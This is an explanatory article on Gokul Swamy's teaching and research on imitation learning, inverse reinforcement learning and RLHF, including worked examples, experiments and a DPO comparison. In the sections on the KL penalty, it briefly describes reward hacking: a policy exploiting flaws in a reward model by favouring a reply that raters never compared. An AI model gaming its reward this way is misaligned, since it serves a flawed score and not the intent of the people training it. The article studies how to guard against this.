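# Gokul Swamy's explanations of imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF

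## Swamy's blog posts, lectures and talks, and the ideas they assume

In machine learning, imitation learning means training a system to act by showing it recordings of an expert. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two outputs, and the system learns from their choices. Researchers use imitation learning mostly for robots and self-driving cars, while RLHF is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Gokul Swamy, a computer scientist who works on both, explains both as a game between a learner that chooses how to behave and a critic that chooses how to judge that behavior.

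Swamy completed his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in April 2026. His advisers were Drew Bagnell and Steven Wu. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), he writes that no one has shaped his thinking about problems more than Bagnell. Two other frequent co-authors, Sanjiban Choudhury and Wen Sun, lead research groups at Cornell. Swamy earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Berkeley, where he worked with the roboticist Anca Dragan. He also spent summers at SpaceX, NVIDIA, Aurora, Microsoft and Google. In spring 2026, he wrote on his homepage that he was on the job market.

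### The explanations, and how far each is in his own voice

The earliest is a blog post for technically minded readers, *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021), which Swamy wrote for the university's ML@CMU blog and the site AIhub republished that August. In August 2023 he explained three of his new conference papers to a general machine learning audience in an interview on the TWIML podcast, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without RL with Gokul Swamy*.

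The fullest explanation is 17-740, a new advanced theory course that Swamy, Bagnell and Wu taught in spring 2025. It starts with online learning and games and moves through robot imitation to language models. The course page, *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025), links to public recordings and to notes on many of the lectures, and Carnegie Mellon University (2025) also offers the notes as a single volume under the same title. Swamy gave a talk at Cornell on the research behind one of these lectures, about what reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning. In July 2025 he and six coauthors published a blog post about training language models on random rewards, written for people who follow that research.

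In February 2026, Swamy gave a public lecture in the University of Toronto's *Colloquium Series* (2026) on robots that recover from their own mistakes, language models trained on conflicting preferences, and the value of reinforcement learning. He presented the same three subjects to his examiners on 20 April, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *RI PhD Thesis* (2026) announcement. The thesis is written for specialists, but each main chapter opens with a short "Author's Note" that summarizes the chapter's argument and identifies the paper it comes from.

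Some of these sources are better evidence of Swamy's own views than others. He is the only author of the 2021 post, which ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are his alone. The Author's Notes, introduction and background chapter of his thesis can also be quoted as his own views. The chapters that the notes accompany mostly reproduce conference papers, so the "we" in them includes his co-authors. The random-rewards post presents the shared views of its seven authors.

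The course notes need more careful reading. Students wrote most of them, and the title page describes them as "lightly edited scribe notes" that likely contain many errors. In the notes on lecture 2, which Bagnell gave and Swamy transcribed, a bound on the number of mistakes includes the factor log₂(4/3), with a stated value of 2.41. That logarithm is about 0.42, and the proof gives its reciprocal, which is 2.41. The notes on lecture 22 have a plus sign where a penalty needs a minus, and they describe a policy that "awards" reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) where the word should be "avoids". A careful reader can correct all three errors from the surrounding text, but a formula that appears only in the notes is worth rederiving before using it.

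Swamy taught lectures 18, 19, 21, 22 and 24, which cover imitation as a game, efficient inverse reinforcement learning, and most of the material on RLHF. Choudhury gave lecture 20, so the definition of the "alignment problem" in its notes is Choudhury's, and Wen Sun gave lecture 23. Swamy studies how agents learn from people. In his biography at Stanford Data Science, "robustly aligned agents" means agents that "gracefully handle situations unseen in their training data".

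### Policies, rewards and horizons

In the 2021 post, Swamy asks how to teach a car to drive around a track. Engineers fit the car with cameras and with sensors on the wheel and pedals, and an expert drives some laps. At each moment the car is in a *state*, here the camera image, and the driver takes an *action*, here a wheel angle and pedal pressure. The recorded sequence of states and actions is a *demonstration*. The car has to learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing its next action in any state. A policy may be random, in which case it gives each possible action a probability.

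The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in one episode. (Some of Swamy's material writes T.) A car that adjusts its controls ten times a second on a one-minute lap has a horizon of 600. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, between −1 and 1 in the thesis, and the performance of a policy π is the total it can expect over the episode:

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

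In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions and observes the rewards to find a policy that makes J as large as possible. Swamy organizes his thesis around two reasons why this is hard. The first is exploration, or experiencing the right outcomes at all. If the agent had only two choices at each step, there would be more than a million possible episodes of 20 steps, and the number of possible 600-step episodes would have 181 digits. The second is specification, or knowing whether an outcome was good. The rules of Go determine who won, but no rule book defines good driving, because speed, safety and comfort all count and nobody has written down how to weigh them against each other. Demonstrations help because the expert has already made those trade-offs, even if she could not put them into a formula.

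### A chatbot as a policy

The same vocabulary fits a language model. The state is the user's prompt plus the part of the reply the model has already produced. The action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The policy is the model's set of probabilities for that token, and the horizon is the length of the reply. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the current state and action fully determine the next state, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces it 18% of the time.

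A car's next state on a real road is harder to predict, because it also depends on other drivers and the road surface. Sun points out in lecture 23 that text makes it easy to return to an earlier state, since a researcher only has to generate again from the same prefix. Swamy contrasts this with robotics, where the equivalent might be placing a humanoid robot halfway through a backflip. In a long conversation, though, the next state also depends on the user's message, which is as unpredictable as another driver. According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, it can then be more natural to treat a whole reply as one action.

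### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer takes a model trained to predict internet text and trains it further on examples of good replies. This is imitation learning, with the replies as demonstrations. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference policy*, which later training starts from and stays close to.

The developer next collects *comparisons*. For example, the model writes two answers to the question of why the sky is blue, and a human rater marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any reply to any prompt a single score. The reward model is typically the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. Finally, the developer uses RL to train the policy to write replies with high scores. In his lectures, Swamy calls these last two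 steps "two-stage RLHF" and assumes the supervised step is already done.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the first explanation of the blue sky scores 2 and the second scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first explanation 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

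To train the reward model, the developer uses this formula in reverse, looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the developer minimizes the total. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first explanation and 1.31 if she picked the second. When a rater makes a choice that the model gave a low probability, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Statisticians call this procedure logistic regression. It assumes that all the raters share one set of scores, apart from random noise, and lecture 24 covers what happens when they don't.

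### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

A reward model is only as good as the comparisons behind it, and for replies unlike any that raters saw, its scores can be badly wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the new policy π moves away from the reference policy π_ref. The quantity to maximize becomes

E[ r(reply) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over replies that the new policy writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The notes on lecture 22 give this formula with a plus sign where the minus should be, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

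Swamy's example in lecture 22 has three possible replies. The reference policy writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. Raters always prefer the first to the second, but no comparison includes the third, so a reward model with scores of 1, 0 and 10 can fit the data well. A policy that maximized only the score would always write the third reply. The penalty rules this out, because the divergence from the reference policy is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a reply that the reference policy never writes. With β at 1, the best policy writes the first reply 73% of the time, the second 27%, and the third never.

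The protection is complete only because the reference policy in the example gives the third reply a probability of exactly zero. A language model in its usual form gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. If the reference policy wrote the third reply once in a thousand times, and the other two equally often, the same formula with β at 1 would raise the third reply's share to 92%. A β of 5 would hold it under 1%, but the policy would then favor the first reply over the second by only about 55 to 45, although the raters were unanimous. So a stronger penalty gives more protection when the reward model is wrong but makes the policy learn less when it is right, and the developer has to choose β without knowing which parts of the model are faulty.

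### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose a learner can drive cautiously or fast, and a critic then chooses whether to judge the lap by speed or by lane-keeping. The invented numbers below are how far the learner falls short of the expert. The learner minimizes this shortfall and the critic maximizes it.

| | Judged by speed | Judged by lane-keeping |
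|---|---|---|
| Drives cautiously | 3 | 0 |
| Drives fast | 0 | 6 |

A learner that always drives cautiously will face the speed test and fall short by 3. One that always drives fast will face the lane test and fall short by 6. But if it drives cautiously on two laps out of three, chosen at random, its average shortfall is 2 whichever test the critic picks. The critic can guarantee the same average by randomly choosing the speed test two times in three. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Nash equilibria often involve randomness, as this one does.

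Swamy brings in a critic because nobody knows the true reward function for driving. A designer may be able to supply a *reward set*, a collection of reward functions by which the learner might be judged. Swamy argues that if the learner does nearly as well as the expert under the reward function in the set where it compares worst, it must do nearly as well under the true one. This follows only if the true reward function is in the set. A larger set makes this more likely but requires the learner to do well under more reward functions. In lecture 24, he uses a different game, in which two policies compete to write the reply that raters prefer.

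Real games of this kind are too large to write out as a table, so the players have to find an equilibrium by repeated play. They can do this with a *no-regret algorithm*, a method whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The thesis gives a small example with three options. In each round, one of the first two has a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 0, and they swap every round. The third always has a loss of 0.01. A learner that keeps switching to whichever option did best in the previous round loses 1 almost every time, or about 100 over a hundred rounds. Always choosing the third option would give a total loss of 1 over the same rounds, and a no-regret algorithm's average loss must eventually be about as low as that option's.

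Suppose the learner uses such an algorithm and the critic answers each of its strategies with the harshest judgment available. The learner's average loss then approaches the lowest loss that any fixed strategy could have achieved against the same judgments. Since the losses can't all be above their average, at least one strategy the learner tried has a worst-case loss no higher than that average, and this strategy is the learner's half of an approximate equilibrium. Swamy credits the method to the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. The guarantee covers the best strategy of the run, which may not be the last, so whoever trains the system still has to work out which one to keep.

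## Why copying an expert fails and how inverse RL helps

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioral cloning*, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But when the policy drives a car, its steering affects what the camera records next. If the car drifts a little to the left, the camera records an image unlike any in the demonstrations, because the expert never drifted. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar. Researchers call these *compounding errors*.

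### Three games against a critic

In the 2021 post, Swamy sorts imitation methods by what they require. Offline methods, such as behavioral cloning, need only the recordings. Online methods also let the car drive and compare its laps with the expert's. Interactive methods need an expert who stays available. The car drives a lap, the expert says what she would have done at each image, and the car trains on her answers. The best-known interactive method is DAgger, which Bagnell published with Stéphane Ross and Geoffrey Gordon in 2011.

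Each method needs some measure of the difference between learner and expert. A poor choice can be disastrous. If half the recordings swerve left around a tree and half swerve right, some measures favor a learner that steers between the two, into the tree. Since nobody knows the right measure in advance, Swamy lets a critic pick the one that makes the learner look worst. The online game is

min over π, max over f: E_π[ f(s, a) ] − E_expert[ f(s, a) ]

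The function f assigns a number to each action in each state. The first average is over the states the learner reaches and the actions it takes when it drives, and the second is over the expert's states and actions. The critic can compare actions only in the expert's states in the offline game, but compares them in the learner's states in the interactive game.

This difference determines how fast losses can grow. If training leaves an error of ε per step in an episode of H steps, the offline learner's total loss grows as εH² in the worst case, and the online learner's as εH. The proofs in Swamy's thesis explain the extra factor of H. An offline critic has no record of where the learner's actions lead, so its functions must represent the total loss an action could cause over the rest of the episode, which can be as high as H, instead of the loss at a single step, which is at most 1. An error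 of ε relative to that larger range can mean a loss of εH at each of the H steps.

The post gives interactive methods a linear bound too, but the thesis makes this conditional by giving the bound as εkH, where k is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. k is small on a wide, empty road, but at the edge of a cliff it can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic in H again.

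### Two policies with the same cloning loss

*Imitation Learning as Game-Solving* (Swamy, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the notes on lecture 18, gives an example with three states. The expert moves from the start to a good state and stays there, earning a reward of 1 per step. Two learners do the same, except that at each step in the good state they have a small chance ε of slipping into a bad state, which earns nothing. The first learner returns to the good state immediately, while the second stays in the bad state forever.

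If ε is 0.001 and a slip can happen on any of 100 steps, the first learner loses about 0.1 of the 100 available reward and the second loses about 4.9. Over 200 steps, the losses are about 0.2 and 19. In the notes, the second loss is εH², which would be 10 for 100 steps, but that is only its order of growth. A typical slip happens about halfway through, so the second learner loses about half the episode's reward.

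The cloning loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the expert's actions in the expert's states. Both learners give the expert's action in the good state a probability of 0.999, so their losses are equal. They differ only in the bad state, which the expert never enters. More demonstrations from the same expert or a better offline method would not help, because no recording of the expert would distinguish the two learners. If the learners act for themselves, the difference appears as soon as each makes a mistake and enters the bad state.

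By practicing, a learner can find out where a mistake leads, but not how much it matters. In the lecture's second example, one policy occasionally slips into a new state and stays there, and another slips equally often into a different new state. If the first state is a "lane change" and the second a "car crash", the first policy is clearly better. Without those labels, the learner has no basis for choosing, so it also needs the reward set. For driving, the notes suggest including distance to the nearest car, distance to the nearest person, distance to the center of the lane, and speed relative to the limit. A designer can write such a list without knowing how to weigh the items, such as how many inches of clearance to give up to arrive five minutes earlier.

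### The inverse RL game

Inverse reinforcement learning combines practice with a reward set R. In lecture 18, Swamy writes it as a game:

max over π, min over f in R: J(π, f) − J(expert, f)

This is the online game with the sign reversed, because f is now a reward. The proof of its guarantee is short. Assume that the true reward r is in R and that the expert's policy is one the learner could choose. By choosing it, the learner would get exactly 0 whatever the critic did. A learner π̂ whose strategy is within ε per step of an equilibrium therefore falls short of the expert by at most about εH under the harshest f, and so also under r:

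J(expert, r) − J(π̂, r) ≤ max over f of [ J(expert, f) − J(π̂, f) ] ≤ εH

(The notes have a minimum over f where this step needs a maximum.)

The ε in this bound is a shortfall in reward, whereas in the three-state example it was the chance of a slip. The learner that never recovers slips with probability 0.001, but its shortfall is about 0.049 per step, so it is far from an equilibrium at ε = 0.001. Inverse RL exposes the learner to the consequences of its slips during training, when it can still correct them. If recovery is impossible, the learner can only slip less often. The thesis acknowledges that the chance of a slip may then have to shrink in proportion to 1/H, which can be hard to achieve.

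In the inverse RL game, the critic looks for rewards under which the expert outscores the current learner, and the learner has to keep up with the expert under all of them. The expert need not be optimal under any of these rewards. Swamy argues that the name "inverse RL" is misleading because it suggests a search for a reward that explains the expert's behavior. A reward that is the same everywhere would meet that goal, since it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. But it is useless to the critic because the learner and the expert score the same.

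### Exploration, and how to avoid most of it

The classical algorithms are inefficient because they solve a new RL problem in every round. The critic picks a reward, the learner uses RL to find the best policy for it, and the critic then picks another. In his lecture 19 slides, *Efficient Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy illustrates the problem with a binary tree. The learner goes left or right at each of H steps, and the critic puts a reward at one of the 2^H endpoints. The learner may have to search the whole tree to find the reward, after which the critic moves it. Swamy compares this to whack-a-mole and points out that it turns imitation into a harder problem. Algorithms that adjust the policy only slightly in each round have the same worst case, because the critic can leave the reward in one place until the learner finds it.

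His remedy is to have the learner only do as well as the expert under the rewards the critic picks, on average over the rounds, instead of looking for the best policy. If the critic chooses its rewards with a no-regret algorithm, then no reward it could have picked will clearly separate the expert from the mixture of the learner's policies. Such a reward would have given the critic a large average gain, and a no-regret critic would have gained nearly as much from the rewards it did pick. But its average gain from those rewards can't be large if the learner did as well as the expert on average.

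Matching the expert takes much less exploration because the demonstrations already show which states a good policy visits. In one version, the learner starts at the last decision of a demonstration and finds the best action there. It then moves back one decision at a time, trying the available actions at each and following the policy it has already learned to the end. In a 20-step tree without randomness, trying both branches at every point on the expert's path takes 420 moves, while the tree has more than a million endpoints. Another version restarts from random moments in the demonstrations and trains a single policy for all steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* presents these methods, and Swamy's 2023 podcast interview takes most of its title from the paper.

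For chapter 4 of the thesis, Swamy and his co-authors tested FILTER, a method that can mix restarts with ordinary starts. They used five simulated tasks with walking robots and mazes, and gave every learner 25 demonstrations. Cloning alone would have matched the expert on the walking tasks, so the team made them harder by sometimes replacing the policy's action with a random one. Over ten training runs, FILTER beat both cloning and standard inverse RL on four of the five tasks. Restarting half the time worked best for the walking tasks, while restarting every time worked best for the mazes.

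According to a footnote in chapter 5, the strongest maze results also depended on training the policy directly on the expert's data, which the original paper did not mention. In the chapter's own test on a large maze, FILTER earned no reward.

Nobody can put a real robot into an arbitrary state from a recording, so Chapter 5 presents two methods that avoid the need to. HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of the learner's experience and the expert's. HyPER uses that mixture to learn a model of the environment and does the restarts inside the model. On simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations and random disturbances, these two methods earned the highest rewards. HyPER used 150,000 steps of practice outside its learned model, while the methods without a model used 1 million.

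In the large maze, cloning beat every earlier interactive method in the comparison, all of which scored zero. HyPE also fell short of cloning until the team added restarts in the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without needing those restarts, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the practice that HyPE with restarts needed. HyPER did worse with only five demonstrations, which may be too few to learn a good model.

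Swamy concedes that the restart method's loss can grow as εH², just as cloning's can. The learner practices from the expert's states, but when it performs the task it has to reach them by itself, and an early mistake may prevent that. In lecture 19, Swamy calls this growth "unavoidable in general" on problems where mistakes cannot be undone.

He still expects restarts to do better than cloning on many ordinary problems. In a thesis example, the expert walks along the middle of three rows, and only the bottom row reduces the reward. Suppose a learner's policy for the second step wrongly moves down 10% of the time, and nothing later brings it back up. Cloning copies the expert's first step and stays in the middle row, so it loses about 10 of 100 reward on average. The restart method tries the alternatives and learns to move up first, which makes the later slip harmless, so it loses nothing.

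### Is interaction necessary and sufficient?

The 2021 post describes interaction, with either a simulator or an expert who answers questions, as "both necessary and sufficient" for good performance. Swamy has since qualified both claims. In the thesis, he says interaction is sufficient only in problems where the learner can recover from mistakes. On a cliff edge, practice may reveal a mistake that nobody can repair. In Lecture 18, he says interaction is necessary for only one of three causes of a cloned policy's mistakes. Having too few demonstrations calls for more data, and failing to find the best available policy in training calls for more computation. Interaction is needed for *misspecification*, where no available policy matches the expert, for example because the driver can look over her shoulder but the car's camera faces forward.

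Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the worst-case gap in performance between the expert and a policy cloned with the usual logarithmic loss grows only linearly with the horizon H. They assumed that the learner can represent the expert's policy, that this policy is deterministic, and that the same policy is used at every step.

The example in Lecture 18 helps explain why. Ten demonstrations of 100 steps contain about 1,000 expert choices and no slips. A policy that slipped 1% of the time would produce such a record with probability of about 0.00004, so the data nearly rule it out. Longer demonstrations rule out even smaller chances of slipping. With n demonstrations of H steps, the largest slip chance ε that still fits the data is roughly 1/(nH), so εH² becomes about H/n. The two learners in the example are still indistinguishable, but a method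 that can find the expert's policy will rarely choose either.

Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert for advice during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions. This result applies more directly to methods like DAgger than to inverse RL, in which the learner practices without further advice. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not increase the cloned policy's loss as a share of the total reward. The quadratic growth returns if the learner needs a separate policy for each step, and can return if the expert acts at random.

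Swamy replies in his thesis that there is no contradiction, because he mostly studies misspecification, where the learner cannot choose the expert's policy. This is only partly convincing, because the main theorems of chapters 3 to 5 and the short proof in lecture 18 all assume that it can. The thesis also has a separate result for misspecification, which shows that inverse RL can still work if some policy performs about as well as the expert, could recover from the learner's mistakes, and rarely disagrees with the learner in the states the learner visits. Swamy also cites a proof by Li and Zhang that interaction reduces the number of individual expert answers a learner needs, even if it does not reduce the number of full demonstrations. The number of answers is the relevant count when a person corrects a robot one action at a time.

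For misspecification, Swamy points to a follow-up by the same researchers, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). It supports his view that, in the worst case, there is little hope of an efficient offline method that keeps the error from growing with H, but it leaves open whether interactive methods can do better. Noisy experts are another reason for interaction, outside lecture 18's three categories. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the learner has access only to a corrupted version of the expert's policy, offline imitation can depend exponentially on the horizon, and that training on the learner's own states with the expert's feedback avoids this.

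### Cloning in robotics, and SAILOR

The worst case is more severe for robots because their movements are continuous. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a small cloning error can grow as 2^H, and that two changes reduce this growth without any interaction. The robot can commit to several actions at a time, known as *action chunking*, or choose each action from an older observation. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), long enough chunks keep the error from growing with the horizon if the robot's surroundings are stable, so that small disturbances die out by themselves. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues had already shown in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) that cloning can reproduce complex expert behavior if low-level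 controllers keep pulling the robot back toward the demonstrated path. These results weaken the claim that interaction is necessary, but they all depend on some source of stability.

Many recent robots use *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. These policies can represent several good ways of doing a task, such as passing a tree on either side. In *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe high success rates, with occasional failures when the policy samples a bad action. They also note that a robot committed to a chunk of preplanned actions reacts late to changes.

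If the demonstrations contain no mistakes, a small deviation can lead a diffusion policy into errors that keep growing, as *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies* (2026) explains, so developers have learned to include imperfect examples. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends looking for the causes of failure in data coverage, chunk length, training choices and the shift to unfamiliar states, rather than blaming supervised learning itself.

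The best recent evidence for Swamy's view comes from *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025). Swamy conceived the project and wrote most of the paper. SAILOR starts with a cloned diffusion policy and lets it practice. It uses this practice and the demonstrations to learn a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a reward model, which scores how closely those results resemble the expert's behavior. During a task, the cloned policy proposes the next eight actions, and a planner tests hundreds of small corrections to them in the world model. The robot takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again.

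The team tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks from three benchmarks, such as opening a door or putting a can in the right bin, with 50 trials for each of three training runs. SAILOR beat diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations on every task and at all three dataset sizes. On three tasks, the team gave the diffusion policies up to 200 demonstrations, five to ten times as many as SAILOR had, but their performance leveled off below SAILOR's after about 100. Inverse RL without a world model also performed worse than SAILOR, even with five times as much practice.

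SAILOR's advantage came from 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice that the cloned policy did not get. Jain and colleagues show that practice can achieve what more demonstrations of the same kind did not, which matters when human time is scarce. They do not show that misspecification caused the plateau, and they did not test the strongest offline alternative. Their cloned policy blended its current prediction with earlier ones and took one action at a time, so executing whole chunks of actions might have narrowed the gap.

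## Why reinforcement learning helps in preference fine-tuning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model used in two-stage RLHF and trains the policy on the comparisons by supervised learning. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but according to the Carnegie Mellon University notes on lecture 22, most if not all leading models use the two-stage procedure. Swamy devotes lectures 21 and 22 and his Cornell talk to explaining why.

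RL's benefit in preference fine-tuning is puzzling because RL seems to have nothing to add. The policy generates new replies during RL, but they are scored by a reward model rather than by people, and that model was trained on the same comparisons that DPO uses. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any.

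### DPO's implicit reward

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a reply, and Z is the rescaling factor, which depends on the prompt but not on the reply. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Every policy therefore has an *implicit reward*, under which it is already the best policy. Suppose the reference policy writes the two explanations of the blue sky equally often. With scores of 2 and 1 and β at 1, the best policy writes them 73% and 27% of the time. Leaving out the constant, their implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, which differ by 1, just as the original scores do. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so the constant cancels. For each comparison of a preferred reply y⁺ with a rejected reply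 y⁻, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

### Why both methods should give the same policy

Suppose the available reward models are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, and training always finds the best solution. Both methods then begin by minimizing the same loss on the same comparisons over the same set of functions, so the reward model r̂ must equal the implicit reward of DPO's policy π̂, up to a constant.

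RL next looks for the best policy under r̂. That policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r̂/β). Substituting β log(π̂/π_ref) for r̂ turns this into π_ref · π̂/π_ref, which equals π̂, so RL ends up with the same policy that DPO had already found. Swamy points out that the first assumption nearly holds in practice, because developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint.

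### A reply that nobody compared

The three-reply example from lecture 22 also shows where the methods can differ. The reference policy writes replies A and B equally often and never writes reply C. Raters always prefer A to B and never compare C with either. Because of the KL penalty, two-stage RLHF never writes C either, even if the reward model scores it highest.

DPO's loss depends only on how much more often the policy writes A than B. With β at 1, a policy that writes A 99% of the time, B 1% and C never has a loss of 0.01, the same as a policy that writes A 9.9% of the time, B 0.1% and C 90%. The KL penalty is an average over replies that the new policy writes, but DPO never samples any.

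This example does not contradict the equivalence proof, because a policy that writes C has an infinite implicit reward for it, which no ordinary reward model can assign. The contrast is weaker for real language models because they give every reply some probability, so the KL penalty no longer rules C out.

### The summarization experiment

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two methods perform equally well in practice. They trained open Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. At each size, the policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. Swamy covers the same research in chapter 7 of his thesis.

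The team used DPO's loss for both methods, so that a difference in training algorithm could not explain the results. Ordinary, or offline, DPO learned from the human comparisons. In *online DPO*, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a new comparison. GPT-4o then judged each policy's summaries of 600 posts against summaries written by people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

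| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the reference policy | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO starting from the reference policy beat one pass of DPO by about 6 win-rate points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. Online DPO also raised the smaller DPO policy's win rate by almost 10 points without new human judgments, while a second pass of DPO added only 2.5. With 600 posts, chance can shift a win rate by about 2 points, so the two online results for the larger model are effectively equal.

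This test only approximates RL as developers use it, because the policy generated all its summaries before online training began. RL normally keeps sampling as the policy changes. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which online DPO closed much, but not all, of the gap between DPO and PPO, a standard RL algorithm. PPO trained on fixed data did about as well as offline DPO. The source of the data therefore seems to matter more than the choice of loss, and full RL may help more than the table shows.

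### Five explanations that fall short

Perhaps a policy learns more from its own replies than from other people's data. Swamy objects that the reward model's labels for those replies contain no new human judgments. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, suggests a more specific benefit: training on the policy's current replies can expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons hide. Swamy's objection doesn't rule this out, because the data processing inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from the comparisons, and a real learner with limited training may extract much less.

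DPO's weak control over unfamiliar replies is another possible explanation for the gap between it and online methods. Swamy accepts that this contributes, and he co-wrote a proof that DPO needs comparisons covering more of the possible replies than online methods need. But a gap remained in the experiment even though both methods used the same form of regularization. In earlier studies, adding a proper KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap either.

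Redundant data can also make a solution easier to compute, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier. If that were why reinforcement learning helps, adding more redundant data should help further. The team had the policy summarize additional posts, which nearly tripled the training set, but the win rates rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger one.

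Reward models might make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the team trained all the models on a narrower set of comparisons, in which GPT-4o chose between summaries written only by the reference policy. If the hypothesis explained online DPO's advantage, that advantage should have shrunk, but online DPO still raised the DPO policy's win rate from 56.8 to 65.2.

The last candidate explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar replies. They did in the team's tests, but they also predicted human choices better on familiar kinds of replies. On held-out comparisons, the smaller reward model had a likelihood score of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. Leaving the reference policy out of the implicit reward raised its score only to 0.567. Swamy and his co-authors therefore don't reject this explanation, but they want to know why the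 ordinary reward model learns more from the same data.

### Easier to check than to write

Swamy argues that reinforcement learning helps because many tasks have a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that solutions are easier to check than to produce. Checking a completed Sudoku takes one look at each row, column and square, while solving it can take a long search. Similarly, a reward model only has to score a finished summary, while a policy has to choose the first word, which requires estimating the quality of the summaries that could follow.

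DPO's implicit reward for a whole reply is computed from the policy's probability for each token, so learning the reward means learning which token to choose at each step. RL can instead compute those choices from the reward model. A footnote in the 2025 paper compares this to a maze. A few comparisons can teach a model to recognize a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but learning a policy means learning which way to turn in every cell.

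Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the first stage of RLHF is likely to find a simple reward model. RL then finds a policy that is optimal for that model. The two stages therefore search only the policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while DPO searches all policies and so needs more comparisons. This would explain RLHF's advantage even when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the first stage is restricted to simple reward models and RL finds the exact optimum, RLHF gives the policy in this smaller set that best fits the comparisons. They do not prove that ordinary training stays within the set of simple reward models.

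There is some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When the team used reward models to pick the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Larger reward models did not help a small policy either.

The team then removed the generation-verification gap in two ways. In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which took little planning. Online DPO raised the DPO policy's win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2. In the other, the team replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words match, in order, those of a hidden reference summary. Computing this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew the reference could copy it as their summary. DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352, though there was room to improve, since a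 second pass of DPO reached 0.358.

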